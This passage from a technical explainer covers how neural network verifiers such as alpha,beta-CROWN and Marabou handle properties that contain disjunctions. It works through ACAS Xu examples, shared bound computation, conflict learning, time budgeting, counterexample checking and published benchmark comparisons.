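- total = p × H + p × q × F + (B₁ + B₂ + …)

H is the time it takes to compute the hidden-layer ranges for one box. F is the time it takes to bound one disjunct's output inequalities once those ranges are known. Each B is the time branch and bound takes on one query that the first bounds leave undecided. Separate runs recompute the hidden-layer ranges for every query, so sharing them saves p × (q − 1) × H.

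In the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, H is much larger than F. We can measure the work in steps, where one step carries one linear function back through one hidden layer. A neuron in the first hidden layer needs no steps, because the value it receives is already a linear function of the inputs, and a neuron in the sixth needs five. H is therefore 50 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 750 steps, while one output inequality needs only six. The three queries of property 8 contain six inequalities in total, so running them together takes 750 + 36 = 786 steps, compared with 2,286 for three separate runs.

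Even the 16 unsimplified terms of property 8 take little computation to bound, because they contain only eight different inequalities and need 798 steps in total. Refuting them can take much longer. A verifier can reach its time limit while working on the contradictory term, y₁ < y₀ and y₀ < y₁. If clear-of-conflict has the lower score in one part of the input box and weak left in another, each inequality holds somewhere, so the test that looks for one impossible inequality fails. Splitting the box does not help unless a cut falls exactly on the boundary between the two parts, because otherwise some smaller box still straddles it. Deleting the term beforehand avoids this problem and takes almost no computation.

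Suppose a classifier has 100 classes, so checking robustness takes 99 queries on the same box, each with one inequality. Take the invented values H = 10 seconds, F = 0.05 seconds and B = 60 seconds.

| | Shared ranges | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| First bounds refute 97 queries | 135 seconds | 1,115 seconds |
| First bounds refute none | 5,955 seconds | 6,935 seconds |

A single query that needs branch and bound takes 70 seconds. With shared ranges, the 99 queries together take about twice as long as that if nearly all of them are settled immediately, and 85 times as long if none are. Sharing saves 980 seconds in both cases, which is 88% of the time separate runs would take in the easy case but only 14% in the hard one.

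### What α,β-CROWN shares

*API Usage*, the documentation for α,β-CROWN's bounding library auto_LiRPA, shows how a program can separate H from F. The library's main function takes a matrix C with one row per output inequality and treats it as an extra linear layer, so one call bounds all the inequalities. The caller can also supply ranges for chosen hidden layers, which the library uses without recomputing. If the caller supplies ranges as a reference instead, the library also computes its own and keeps the tighter of the two.

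According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* page, the library by default optimizes only the last layer's bounds and leaves the hidden-layer ranges fixed. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN's competition entry optimizes the hidden and final layers jointly. The resulting ranges remain valid for other disjuncts on the same box, although they may suit one disjunct better than another. But when Zhou and colleagues tighten ranges by clipping with a disjunct's own output inequality, those ranges are valid only for that disjunct.

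In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN works in three stages:

1. An attack follows gradients from a large batch of starting points in search of a counterexample. If it finds one, the whole run stops.
2. One round of bound propagation tries to prove the property. If it fails, its hidden-layer ranges become the starting point for the next stage.
3. Branch and bound works through a single stack that holds the unresolved subproblems of every disjunct. The tool also looks for counterexamples in the smaller boxes as it proceeds.

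The common stack suits a graphics processor, which can bound hundreds of boxes in about the time it takes to bound one, until its memory or arithmetic units are full. Several disjuncts with small search trees can share a batch and finish in little more time than one would take alone, so the B terms in the formula overlap instead of adding up. But a hard disjunct can fill the batch by itself, and the others then have to wait.

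The verifier can share less work between disjuncts once it starts splitting the input box, because it has to compute new hidden-layer ranges for each smaller box. Each disjunct has its own entries on the stack, so if the verifier has to check the left half of the box for two disjuncts, it may compute the hidden-layer ranges for that half twice.

MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation for a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists settings that control the batches. By default, the tool optimizes the bounds for at most 32 rival classes at a time, a number limited by GPU memory, and runs up to 100 rounds of optimization per group. With 99 rivals, there would be four groups and up to 400 rounds. Another option drops, before optimization starts, the rivals that plain bound propagation has already refuted. If nine rivals remained, they would fit in one group and need at most 100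 rounds. This option is off by default, so a user with many easy disjuncts may want to turn it on. The attack runs before the bounding and stops at the first counterexample by default.

Memory limits how much work queries can share, because each extra row or box adds coefficients that the processor must hold. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify GPU memory as the practical limit for standard bound propagation, which keeps the weights and the coefficient matrices on a single device. They split both between two GPUs, which roughly halved the peak memory on each.

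The way a property is written can also prevent sharing. Some properties, such as monotonicity, need two copies of a network. Roy and colleagues point out that users of VNN-LIB 1.0 had to merge the copies into one model file, which prevented solvers from sharing bounds between them. Version 2.0 lets users declare one network equal to another, so a solver can recognize the copies.

### Joining several boxes in one problem

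Batching runs the boxes side by side but still treats each as a separate problem. BaVerLy, the method used in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), combines input regions that produce similar values inside the network. It computes ranges for each region up to some hidden layer, then writes the rest of the network as a single optimization problem with a variable I for each region. Exactly one of these variables is 1 and the others are 0.

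Suppose that a neuron's output lies between 1 and 2 for region A, and between 6 and 8 for region B. The constraints on its value z are:

- z ≥ 1 × I_A and z ≤ 2 × I_A + 8 × (1 − I_A)
- z ≥ 6 × I_B and z ≤ 8 × I_B + 8 × (1 − I_B)

If I_A is 1, the constraints reduce to 1 ≤ z ≤ 2, and if I_B is 1, they reduce to 6 ≤ z ≤ 8. This excludes the values between 2 and 6, which a single range covering both regions would allow. Because every neuron in the layer uses the same I_A and I_B, the solver cannot combine one neuron's range from region A with another's from region B.

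If the joint problem has no counterexample, the property holds for every region in the group. Otherwise the verifier has spent time on the joint problem and still has to identify which regions violate the property, so the method saves time mainly when most groups pass.

### Computing the reachable outputs first

Some verifiers compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from the input box, then compare this set with each disjunct. Ladner and colleagues describe three such tools. NNV and nnenum use star sets, and CORA uses zonotopes.

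A star set consists of all points c + a₁v₁ + … + aᵣvᵣ, where c and the v's are fixed vectors and the numbers a₁ to aᵣ satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each a ranges independently from −1 to 1. A linear layer maps a star set to another star set by transforming c and the v's. At a ReLU that can be either active or inactive, an exact method splits the set in two, while an approximate method keeps one set but enlarges it.

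To test a disjunct against a star set, the verifier can add the disjunct's output inequalities to the list and use a linear programming solver to check whether any values of the a's satisfy them all. Because the solver considers the inequalities together, this test can succeed where bounding them one at a time fails. In the earlier example with scores x, −x and 0.5, the reachable outputs form a line segment, and the solver immediately finds that no x satisfies both x > 0.5 and −x > 0.5. In the version with ReLUs, where no weighted sum of the margins worked, an exact method produces one segment for x ≤ 0 and one for x ≥ 0, so the verifier only has to solve two small linear problems. Neither has a solution, because on each segment one of the first two scores is always 0 and cannot exceed the third score, which is 1.

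If an exact set meets a disjunct, the solver's values for the a's also identify an input that is a counterexample. If the set is enlarged, the input may be a false alarm, so the verifier has to run the network on it to check.

With this design, an additional disjunct takes little extra computation as long as there are few sets. An exact analysis may produce thousands. With 5,000 star sets, property 8 needs up to 15,000 linear problems, and a property with 99 disjuncts needs up to 495,000. NNV uses the exact method only after simulating a fixed number of inputs and trying increasingly precise approximations. CORA uses the specification during its computation to repeatedly enclose the inputs that might be unsafe. This focuses the search, but an enclosure computed for one disjunct gives no information about the inputs that might satisfy another.

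### What separate runs lose

A user who writes one file per disjunct and runs the verifier separately on each gets none of this sharing. The verifier reloads the network and recomputes the hidden-layer ranges in each run, and it loses whatever it learned during the search when the run ends. For example, it might prove in one run that two neurons are never active together anywhere in the input box. That fact also holds for the next disjunct, but the verifier has to prove it again.

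*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes a way to keep such facts in Marabou. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that the verifier has shown to be impossible for a query, for example "neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive". The method records a conflict whenever the search closes a branch. When a later query starts, the method loads the earlier conflicts that apply to that query into CaDiCaL, a solver for pure true-or-false logic. At each step of the search, after the usual bound propagation, Marabou passes the current neuron states to CaDiCaL. If they contradict a stored conflict, Marabou abandons the branch. CaDiCaL can also use the conflict in the example to deduce that neuron 8 must be active if neuron 3 is.

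The paper times Marabou with and without reuse on two tasks. One is finding the largest perturbation that leaves a handwritten digit's label unchanged, which takes a series of queries with different radii. The other comes from training a stability certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, where Marabou divides the input region whenever a query times out.

| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Tasks solved |
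|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe perturbation | 315.6 seconds | 233.5 seconds | 160, then 185 of 1,000 |
| Docking controller | 84.1 seconds | 43.9 seconds | 489, then 491 of 491 |

These are speedups of 1.35 and 1.92 times. The docking figures leave out 189 of the 680 original queries, which Marabou solved without splitting, so they could not benefit. On a third task, finding a small set of pixels that determines a traffic sign's label, only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that could be reused, and the final sets shrank by 0.5% on average.

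None of the three experiments reuses conflicts between the disjuncts of one property, and doing so directly would be unsound. A conflict carries over only if the later query refines the earlier one. The weak-right and strong-left queries of property 8 have the same input box, but neither output region contains the other, so neither query refines the other. Marabou might rule out a combination of neuron states only because weak right never beats both safe actions there. The same combination could still contain a strong-left counterexample, so discarding it could produce a false unsat.

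The definition does allow conflicts to be reused indirectly, because each disjunct is a refinement of the whole disjunction. A solver that accepts "or" could attempt the undivided query briefly and pass its conflicts on to every disjunct. Similarly, if an attempt on the enclosing box of property 6 timed out, the solver could reuse the conflicts from that attempt on both of the original boxes. The paper does not test either arrangement.

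Marabou has a simpler mechanism that works for all disjuncts. It can keep the encoded network and the input limits in place, add one disjunct's constraints, solve the query, then replace those constraints with the next disjunct's. This avoids repeating the setup, but Marabou still has to search again for each disjunct.

### Combining the answers

| Answers to the individual queries | Combined verdict |
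|---|---|
| All are unsat | unsat: the property holds |
| At least one has a valid counterexample | sat: the property fails, whatever the other answers are |
| No counterexample, and at least one query timed out or crashed | undecided |

An unsat verdict requires refuting every disjunct, while a sat verdict requires only one satisfiable disjunct. If each of 99 queries independently had a 1% chance of timing out, all of them would finish only 37% of the time. VNN-COMP gives no credit for partial progress, so a tool that refutes 98 of 99 disjuncts and times out on the last scores zero.

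A partial result can still be useful. If the weak-right and strong-right queries of property 8 are unsat and the strong-left query times out, the network can violate the property only by advising strong left. When there are several input boxes, the property is proved on each box whose queries are all unsat.

A combined unsat is reliable only if every answer behind it is. Ladner and colleagues note that SobolBox searches for extreme outputs without guaranteeing that it has found them, so its unsat answers are unsound. They also report that one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. If each of 99 unsat answers is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%, the probability that all of them are correct can be as low as 90.1%.

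### Dividing the time limit

VNN-COMP sets one time limit per instance, however many disjuncts it contains. The 200 instances of the CIFAR-100 image benchmark have a total time limit of 5.6 hours, or about 100 seconds each. Splitting that time equally among the 99 rival classes would leave about one second for each class.

Giving each query an equal share of the time limit wastes time when the queries differ in difficulty. Suppose 97 queries need 0.1 seconds each and two need 15 seconds each. The total is 39.7 seconds, which is within the limit, but with one second per query the two hard ones time out and the property stays undecided. Running the queries one after another without individual limits would work here. However, if one query needed an hour and came first, the verifier would never reach the rest, including any that had an easy counterexample.

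A common compromise is to give every query a short time limit at first, then a longer one to those that remain unsolved. With limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, the two hard queries take 30 seconds each if they restart from scratch each time, and the whole set takes 69.7 seconds. If a query needs more than the first limit, restarting with doubled limits takes less than three times as long in total as the query needs. The docking experiment used a similar schedule, starting at 5 seconds and multiplying the limit by 1.5 after each split of the input region. A verifier that keeps all the disjuncts on one stack avoids restarts.

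The order of the queries doesn't change the total time when all of them are unsat, because every one has to finish. It matters when one is sat, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds that one. This is a reason to run a quick attack on all the disjuncts before trying to prove any of them.

### Checking a counterexample

A single counterexample decides the verdict, so a program should check the counterexample before cancelling the other queries. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organizers took only the input from the tool's answer and computed the output themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes trained networks. If tools disagreed, the one that answered sat had to support that answer with a valid input.

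A tool still gets full points if the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on one program's rounding, so borderline cases may come out differently in another program.

Suppose a network scores clear-of-conflict at 1.00000, weak right at 1.00005 and every other advisory higher. The aircraft receives clear-of-conflict, so property 8 holds for this input. But weak right misses the lowest score by 0.00005, which is within the competition's tolerance, so the competition would accept the input as a counterexample. A user who needs a definite answer should treat that query as undecided and continue with the others, because strong left or strong right may have a clear counterexample.

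The check should evaluate the whole disjunction, not only the disjunct that produced the input, because small rounding differences can move an output from the weak-right region into the strong-left region, where it still violates the property. Rounding can also move an input outside its box. The 32-bit number closest to 0.7 is slightly below 0.7, so if a box has a lower limit of 0.7, a verifier that returns its exact corner can supply an input just outside the box. Rounding towards the inside of the box prevents this, but the verifier then has to run the network again, because the output may have changed.

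## How Marabou handles disjunctions without splitting them first

Marabou can take a property that contains an "or" as a single query. It stores the disjunction alongside the ReLUs, works on the linear constraints first, and splits the disjunction into cases only if it cannot solve the query otherwise.

### A disjunction as a constraint with cases

Wu and colleagues describe four kinds of constraints in Marabou 2.0: limits on single variables, other linear constraints, piecewise-linear constraints, and more general non-linear constraints. A piecewise-linear constraint becomes linear once the solver picks a case. A ReLU has two cases, active and inactive, and a disjunction has one case per alternative. All piecewise-linear constraints share the same internal interface, so the same search code can split a ReLU or an "or" in the property. The paper lists the disjunction as "DNF" because each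 alternative can be an "and" of several linear constraints.

In Python, the function `addDisjunctionConstraint` takes a list of alternatives, each of which is a list of equations or inequalities. In outline, the list for ACAS Xu property 8 is:

```
[ [y0 - y2 >= 0,  y1 - y2 >= 0],     weak right
  [y0 - y3 >= 0,  y1 - y3 >= 0],     strong left
  [y0 - y4 >= 0,  y1 - y4 >= 0] ]    strong right
```

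A Marabou query can contain several disjunctions, all of which must hold, so an "and" of "or"s does not need to be expanded into an "or" of "and"s first. Under the assumptions used earlier, the object-detection property fits in one query of 845 disjunctions with 20 alternatives each, though Marabou may still be unable to solve it.

Simplifying the property first is still worthwhile. If a user entered property 8 as two disjunctions of four comparisons, with ≥ in place of >, Marabou could report the harmless tie between the two safe actions as a counterexample. Using the three alternatives above avoids this error.

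### The order of work

Marabou first propagates bounds through all the constraints repeatedly. If the bounds leave a piecewise-linear constraint with only one possible case, it becomes an ordinary linear constraint. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Tighten the bounds for the current branch.
2. Replace each undecided ReLU with linear limits and look for a solution to the resulting linear problem. If there is none, close the branch.
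3. Check the solution against the exact ReLUs and disjunctions. If it satisfies them all, return sat.
4. Otherwise choose one undecided constraint, create a branch for each of its cases, and start again in each branch.

Case splitting is called lazy because it comes last. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) point out that the relaxed problem in step 2 is a linear program if the property is linear. An "or" is not linear, so the linear program must leave it out or replace it with a weaker constraint until only one alternative remains.

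The same paper introduced DeepSoI, a procedure that Marabou 2.0 runs before it splits. For a ReLU with input z and output r, DeepSoI measures the error as the smaller of r − z and r, which is zero only when the ReLU holds exactly. It adds up these errors and randomly searches combinations of neuron states for a solution where the sum is zero. If the search fails, Marabou splits on the constraint with the largest estimated effect on the sum. Wu and colleagues say DeepSoI covers all the piecewise-linear activation functions that Marabou supports. A user's disjunction is not an activation function, so the search may do nothing to satisfy it, leaving that to the case splits.

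Marabou can make and undo a split with little computation because it adds helper variables during preprocessing, so that choosing an alternative only changes variable limits. For weak right, these variables could be a = y₀ − y₂ and b = y₁ − y₂. Marabou raises the lower limits of a and b to 0 when it chooses this alternative and restores the old limits when it leaves it. The equations stay the same throughout the search, and Wu and colleagues found that this cut the running time of Marabou's linear solver by more than half.

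### A query with two disjunctions and one ReLU

Suppose that a network has inputs p, from −2 to 2, and q, from 0 to 4. It has one hidden neuron, r = ReLU(p), and one output, y = r + q. The query contains two disjunctions:

- p + q ≥ 1.5 **or** (p ≤ −1 and q ≤ 0.5)
- y ≥ 7 **or** (0.75 ≤ y ≤ 1)

Each disjunction has two choices and the ReLU has two, which makes eight combinations. Since r is at most 2 and q is at most 4, y is at most 6. This excludes y ≥ 7, so the second disjunction becomes the linear constraint 0.75 ≤ y ≤ 1. The new limit on y reduces the upper limits of p, q and r to 1.

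These limits do not exclude either alternative of the first disjunction. One solution to the linear problem is p = 0, q = 0.75, r = 0 and y = 0.75, which satisfies the ReLU but neither alternative, so suppose the solver now splits the first disjunction.

In the branch with p + q ≥ 1.5, the linear bounds on the ReLU include r ≥ p, so y = r + q ≥ p + q ≥ 1.5, which contradicts y ≤ 1. In the other branch, p ≤ −1 makes the neuron inactive, so r = 0 and y = q ≤ 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.75. Both branches are contradictory, so the query is unsat, and the solver never had to split the ReLU.

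| Combinations | How the solver excludes them |
|---|---|
| Four with y ≥ 7 | One bound, before the search starts |
| Two with p + q ≥ 1.5 | One linear problem, for both ReLU states |
| One with p ≤ −1, neuron active | The limit on p rules out this state |
| One with p ≤ −1, neuron inactive | The limits on q and y contradict each other |

The branch with p ≤ −1 needed the split. Before the split, the ReLU's upper bound was a straight line from 0 at p = −2 to 1 at p = 1, which allowed r to reach 1/3 at p = −1. With q = 0.5, this gives y = 0.83, within the permitted range. Choosing p ≤ −1 removed the approximation, because the ReLU's output is exactly 0 there.

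Rewriting this query in DNF would give only four easy conjunctive queries, so keeping the disjunctions saves very little work here. The saving can grow with the number of disjunctions. With ten more two-way disjunctions, DNF would produce 4,096 queries, and y ≥ 7 would appear in 2,048 of them. A solver that keeps the disjunctions excludes y ≥ 7 only once.

### The 784 binary pixels

Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example* applies the function to a classifier of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel of a 28 × 28 image. For each pixel, the script adds the limits 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the disjunction "x = 0 or x = 1", making 784 disjunctions of two equations each. Converting them to DNF would produce a conjunctive query for every possible black-and-white image, or 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) queries.

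The script puts no condition on the output, so every black-and-white image is a valid answer. A user could pick one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ queries at random and get sat immediately. The example shows how to use the interface, and its final check confirms that the returned pixels are within 0.0000001 of 0 or 1, but it does not test whether Marabou can prove anything about all the images.

For such a proof, the solver would begin with the box in which every pixel ranges from 0 to 1. If the bounds over this box already refute the output condition, no pixel needs a split. If they do not, the simplex method used by Marabou's own linear solver limits how many pixels can be fractional in a given solution. In a standard simplex solution, the number of variables strictly between their limits is at most the number of equations. With 200 equations, at least 584 of the 784 pixels would be exactly 0 or 1 without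 a split. The remaining pixels may still need splits, and each split can make other pixels fractional.

### What lazy splitting can save

In the worst case, the search is still exponential. The tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) puts the potential size of the search tree at about 2 to the power of the number of neurons. A disjunction with three alternatives can triple this. For property 8 on a network with 300 ReLUs, the limit is 3 × 2³⁰⁰ leaves, the same as the total for three separate conjunctive queries, so any gain over separate queries has to come from closing branches early.

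The gain also depends on the order of the splits. If the solver splits property 8's disjunction at the start, it may have to repeat the same ReLU splits in each of the three subtrees, which share only the work done before the split. If it splits some ReLUs first, it may find a combination of neuron states that no input in the box can produce. Closing that branch once excludes the combination for weak right, strong left and strong right. But until the solver splits the disjunction, it can't use the output inequalities of any single alternative, which could have closed other branches sooner.

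An undecided disjunction does little to tighten the bounds, because any bound derived from it must hold in every remaining alternative. The solver can therefore keep only the loosest bound among them. In ACAS Xu property 6, this means that before the split, the disjunction restricts the angle θ only to the box enclosing both alternatives. Marabou's CROWN-style analysis starts with that box's loose bounds, whereas two separate queries start with tighter ones.

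Wu and colleagues say that both preprocessing and the layer-by-layer bound computation support disjunctions, but they do not specify what either derives from them. The pixel example sets the limits 0 and 1 explicitly, although they follow from the disjunction. Setting known limits this way is worthwhile because extra valid limits do not change the answer and may tighten the bounds throughout the network.

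Marabou can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Disjunctions are on the list of constraints this interface supports, too. In this mode, Marabou still does the preprocessing and bound analysis, but Gurobi selects which alternatives to explore.

### Formulas with more than two levels

Each alternative must be an "and" of linear constraints, with no "or" inside it. If each letter stands for a linear inequality, "(A and (B or C)) or D" does not fit. A user can distribute it into "(A and B) or (A and C) or D", which adds only one alternative here, but distributing a larger formula can make it grow exponentially.

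The alternative is to add a helper variable t and two disjunctions:

- (t = 1 and A) **or** (t = 0 and D)
- t = 0 **or** B **or** C

If t is 1, A must hold, along with B or C. If t is 0, D must hold and the second disjunction is already satisfied. The pair therefore has a solution exactly when the original formula does. Each nested "or" needs about one helper variable and one more disjunction, so the encoding grows roughly in proportion to the formula's size. However, the solver may have to split on both disjunctions, and as long as t lies between 0 and 1, it can infer little from the bounds about which inequalities apply.

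### Proofs of unsat answers

When Marabou answers unsat, it can produce a proof that a separate program checks. The proof is a tree that follows the search, with a node for every case split. Each leaf contains weights for a set of linear constraints, chosen so that the weighted sum is a contradiction. In the branch above with p + q ≥ 1.5, all the weights can be 1. Adding r − p ≥ 0 gives r + q ≥ 1.5, and adding y ≤ 1, where y = r + q, gives 0 ≥ 0.5.

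When a proof splits on a disjunction, the checker has to confirm that the proof tree has a branch for every disjunct. If someone splits the property into separate queries beforehand, each query on the list can have a valid proof even if the list is missing one. Checking a proof of the unsplit query would catch a missing branch, but not a disjunct that the user forgot to write.

Wu and colleagues list disjunctions among the constraints that proof production supports. They tested it on 180 ACAS Xu queries, for which Marabou produced 113 certificates with more than 1.46 million leaves. The test probably did not include disjunctions, because 180 is the number of queries for properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and those properties contain no "or" after negation. Proof production does not work with Marabou's parallel mode, and Isac still reported this restriction in July 2026.

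Later work on these proofs focuses on ReLUs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) defines a query as a linear program plus a set of ReLU constraints, with no separate component for disjunctions. Their best method removes unneeded intermediate results and shrinks the proofs by 37% to 82% on average, but adds 7% to 20% to the verification time. They expect the method to extend to other piecewise-linear activation functions.

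### Picid and conflict learning

Marabou 2.0 does not record why a branch failed. Solvers for true-or-false logic (SAT solvers) record this through conflict-driven clause learning, in which they identify the choices that caused a contradiction and add a clause that forbids that combination.

Suppose the solver in the small example had first fixed the ReLU as active and then chosen p + q ≥ 1.5. The contradiction uses r ≥ p, which holds in both ReLU states, so it does not depend on the ReLU being active. The learned clause therefore rules out the alternative p + q ≥ 1.5 in both states, and the solver does not have to try it again with the neuron inactive.

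*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of learning to Marabou by connecting it to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL searches over neuron states, and Marabou checks whether the linear constraints can hold in those states. When Marabou refutes a combination of states, Picid traces the proof backwards to find the choices it depends on, then gives CaDiCaL the resulting clause.

Picid's true-or-false variables represent only the states of ReLUs, and Isac and colleagues describe disjunction in the specification as "not yet natively supported". In the MNIST_FC benchmark of digit classifiers, each property is a disjunction of nine constraints, so they split every property into nine subqueries. Connecting Marabou to a SAT solver added conflict learning but lost Marabou's existing native support for disjunctions.

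A natural extension would give each alternative its own true-or-false variable and require at least one to be true. A learned clause that involves only neuron states would then apply to all nine alternatives. With nine separate subqueries, the solver has to learn that clause again in each one, unless it can carry conflicts from one query to the next.

Isac and colleagues compared Picid with a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. They allowed 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC, and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. The single-core runs isolate the effect of conflict learning. The parallel version used 16 cores.

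| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved by Picid | Solved by parallel Picid | Average seconds per unsat query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 124 | 139 | 154 | 647, 256, 147 |
| CERSYVE (control) | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 253, 90, 56 |
| SAFENLP (language) | 1,080 | 780 | 875 | 902 | 115, 19, 9 |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 203 | 242 | 263 | 336, 58, 52 |

The last column gives the three programs' average times, in the same order, on the queries that all of them solved. On one core, Picid was 2.5 to 6 times as fast as Marabou on unsat queries, where learning from refuted branches helps most because the solver has to refute all of them. For sat queries the results were mixed, and on MNIST_FC the average time rose from 586 to 1,037 seconds.

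The MNIST_FC figures count the 540 subqueries produced by splitting each of 60 properties into nine. A property is proved only if all nine of its subqueries are unsat. Single-core Picid returned unsat for 212 subqueries, which is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 23 proved properties. The table therefore shows that conflict learning speeds up the individual parts of a split disjunction, but not how many of the original properties Picid decided.

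An independent checker, Carcara, accepted nearly all the proofs it finished checking. The exceptions were mostly in CERSYVE, where rounding errors affected both tools. In one case, Picid wrongly returned unsat for a query that Marabou found to be sat, and Picid's proof contained a marked gap where the error could have occurred.

### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT also combines a SAT-style search with a procedure for networks. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduced it with clause learning, restarts, and backtracking that can skip over several choices to return to one that caused the contradiction. DPLL(T) is the standard SMT design. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report that the tool came second at VNN-COMP 2024.

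This design does not by itself give NeuralSAT native support for disjunctions. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), NeuralSAT searches a logical formula that represents the activation states of neurons. A separate component uses linear programming and bounds to check whether those states are compatible with the property. The search returns sat when it has a consistent state for every neuron.

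Fixing the state of every neuron is enough for a conjunctive property, because the ReLU network is then linear and a single linear program can decide the rest. If the property contains an "or", a choice between the disjuncts remains. The neuron variables cannot represent that choice, so NeuralSAT must either split the specification before the search or test the disjuncts one by one in the component that checks the property.

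NeuralSAT takes its specifications as VNN-LIB files, which can contain "or", but this doesn't show which of the two arrangements it uses. Splitting before the search is more likely, since VNN-COMP parsers traditionally deliver the specification as a list of conjunctions. Either arrangement differs from Marabou's, where the search can branch on a disjunction just as it does on a ReLU.

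## Measured comparisons of splitting and native support

Afzal and colleagues came closest to directly comparing splitting with native support. They gave Marabou the same properties in two forms and compared the results with those of α,β-CROWN, but none of their runs split a property into DNF queries. Competition results cover many more tools, but few of the instances contain a difficult "or".

### The experiment

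Afzal and colleagues tested image classifiers from VNN-COMP 2021 to 2024 on the confidence and top-k variants of robustness described earlier. They count 8,870 benchmarks, but the four datasets supply only 458 combinations of a network and a robustness file: 90 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 305 for small photographs (CIFAR-10), 45 for German traffic signs and 18 for ImageNet. They must therefore have counted most combinations many times, presumably once for each variant and confidence threshold.

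There were three configurations:

- Marabou, with the property entered directly as constraints through its Python interface
- Marabou, with the property encoded as extra network layers
- α,β-CROWN, with the property encoded as extra network layers

The encoding gives each inequality a ReLU neuron and adds the results at each "and" or "or", so a nested formula becomes a few layers with a single output. A sum of zero means "true" for an "and" but "false" for an "or", so the encoding subtracts each result from a constant before passing it to the next level. The verifier then only has to decide whether the final output can cross a small threshold η of 0.0001.

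For top-2-relaxed robustness with ten classes, the formula has 25 inequalities and needs 27 extra ReLUs. An unsat answer still proves the original property. A sat answer may come from an output that misses the counterexample condition by up to 2η, but Afzal and colleagues saw no such case.

They did not run α,β-CROWN without the layers, because it has no interface for entering complex properties directly. But it reads competition files, which allow an "or" of "and"s (DNF). After the simplifications described earlier, none of the tested variants needs more than 16 terms for ten classes, so a DNF run was possible.

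### Timeouts

Marabou ran out of memory on many instances from the three larger datasets, so Afzal and colleagues restricted the three-way comparison to the MNIST networks, which are small (512 to 1,536 ReLUs). α,β-CROWN with layers performed best, followed by Marabou with layers and then Marabou with direct constraints. Marabou's timeout rates appear only in a plot, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

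For α,β-CROWN, the appendix prints exact rates for the top-k variants, all with k or K equal to 2:

| Property | Terms needed | MNIST timeouts | CIFAR-10 timeouts | CIFAR-10 proofs (of 305) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 9 | 10.0% | 13.4% | 220 |
| Top-2 | 16 | 8.5% | 41.3% | 138 |
| Top-2-relaxed | 8 | 7.8% | 39.3% | 157 |
| Top-2-affinity | 8 or 9 | 3.3% | 37.4% | 162 |

The number of proofs can be calculated from the printed percentages. The affinity variant needs eight terms if the image's top two classes share a user-defined group, and nine otherwise.

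Under relaxed robustness, which ignores low-confidence counterexamples, the MNIST timeouts disappeared at confidence thresholds above 80%. On traffic signs, 3 of the 45 instances timed out at every threshold. On ImageNet, 11 of the 18 instances timed out under ordinary robustness. At thresholds of 60% and 80%, 12 timed out, because α,β-CROWN no longer found the one counterexample it had found under ordinary robustness. At 90% and 95%, it proved that instance safe.

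On CIFAR-10, plain top-2 robustness has the highest timeout rate, although its negation is a simple "or" of 16 inequalities with no nested conditions. Nesting, which Afzal and colleagues suggest may explain the extra timeouts, therefore doesn't account for this result. Top-2 robustness may just be harder to prove, since it also depends on the gap between the second and third classes, which can be small even when the first is far ahead.

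The top-2-relaxed result needs another explanation. Ordinary robustness implies top-2-relaxed robustness, because keeping the same first class is enough to satisfy the relaxed property. α,β-CROWN proved ordinary robustness on 220 instances, so the relaxed property holds on all of them too, but it proved that property on only 157 instances. At least 63 of the 120 timeouts were therefore on instances that it had proved robust with a simpler query.

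### The objections to DNF

Afzal and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding disjunctive normal form (DNF): the number of terms can grow exponentially, the verifier cannot use information derived from one clause when it checks another, and its code may need changes.

The number of terms in a DNF can grow exponentially, but the growth was modest for the properties tested. With ten classes, none of them gives more than 1,296 terms even before simplification. With the 43 traffic-sign classes, relaxed robustness gives 1,806 terms, which simplify to 42. A comparison would have required simplifying the formulas first, but the size of the DNF did not rule it out.

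The objection about reuse applies less to α,β-CROWN than to separate runs, because α,β-CROWN can share hidden-layer ranges between disjuncts on the same input box. The experiment did not measure how much information the solvers reused, but it does suggest that joining the alternatives itself makes a property harder to prove. The eight terms of the top-2-relaxed property are among the nine terms of ordinary robustness, so refuting the nine also refutes the eight. If the ordinary runs used the original competition files, which list the nine terms as separate disjuncts, then splitting would have given at least 220 proofs on CIFAR-10, compared with 157 from the layers.

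One possible reason is that a joined query must rule out every alternative in each branch. Suppose that refuting each of two disjuncts takes 100 subproblems, and that the two searches split on different neurons. Run separately, they need 200 subproblems in total. A joint search that splits on both sets of neurons could need up to 10,000, unless it first splits on one of the added ReLUs to separate the alternatives. The loss did not appear on MNIST, where the number of proofs rose from 63 to 74 out of 90. α,β-CROWN uses the optimizer Gurobi on those small networks, so its search works differently there.

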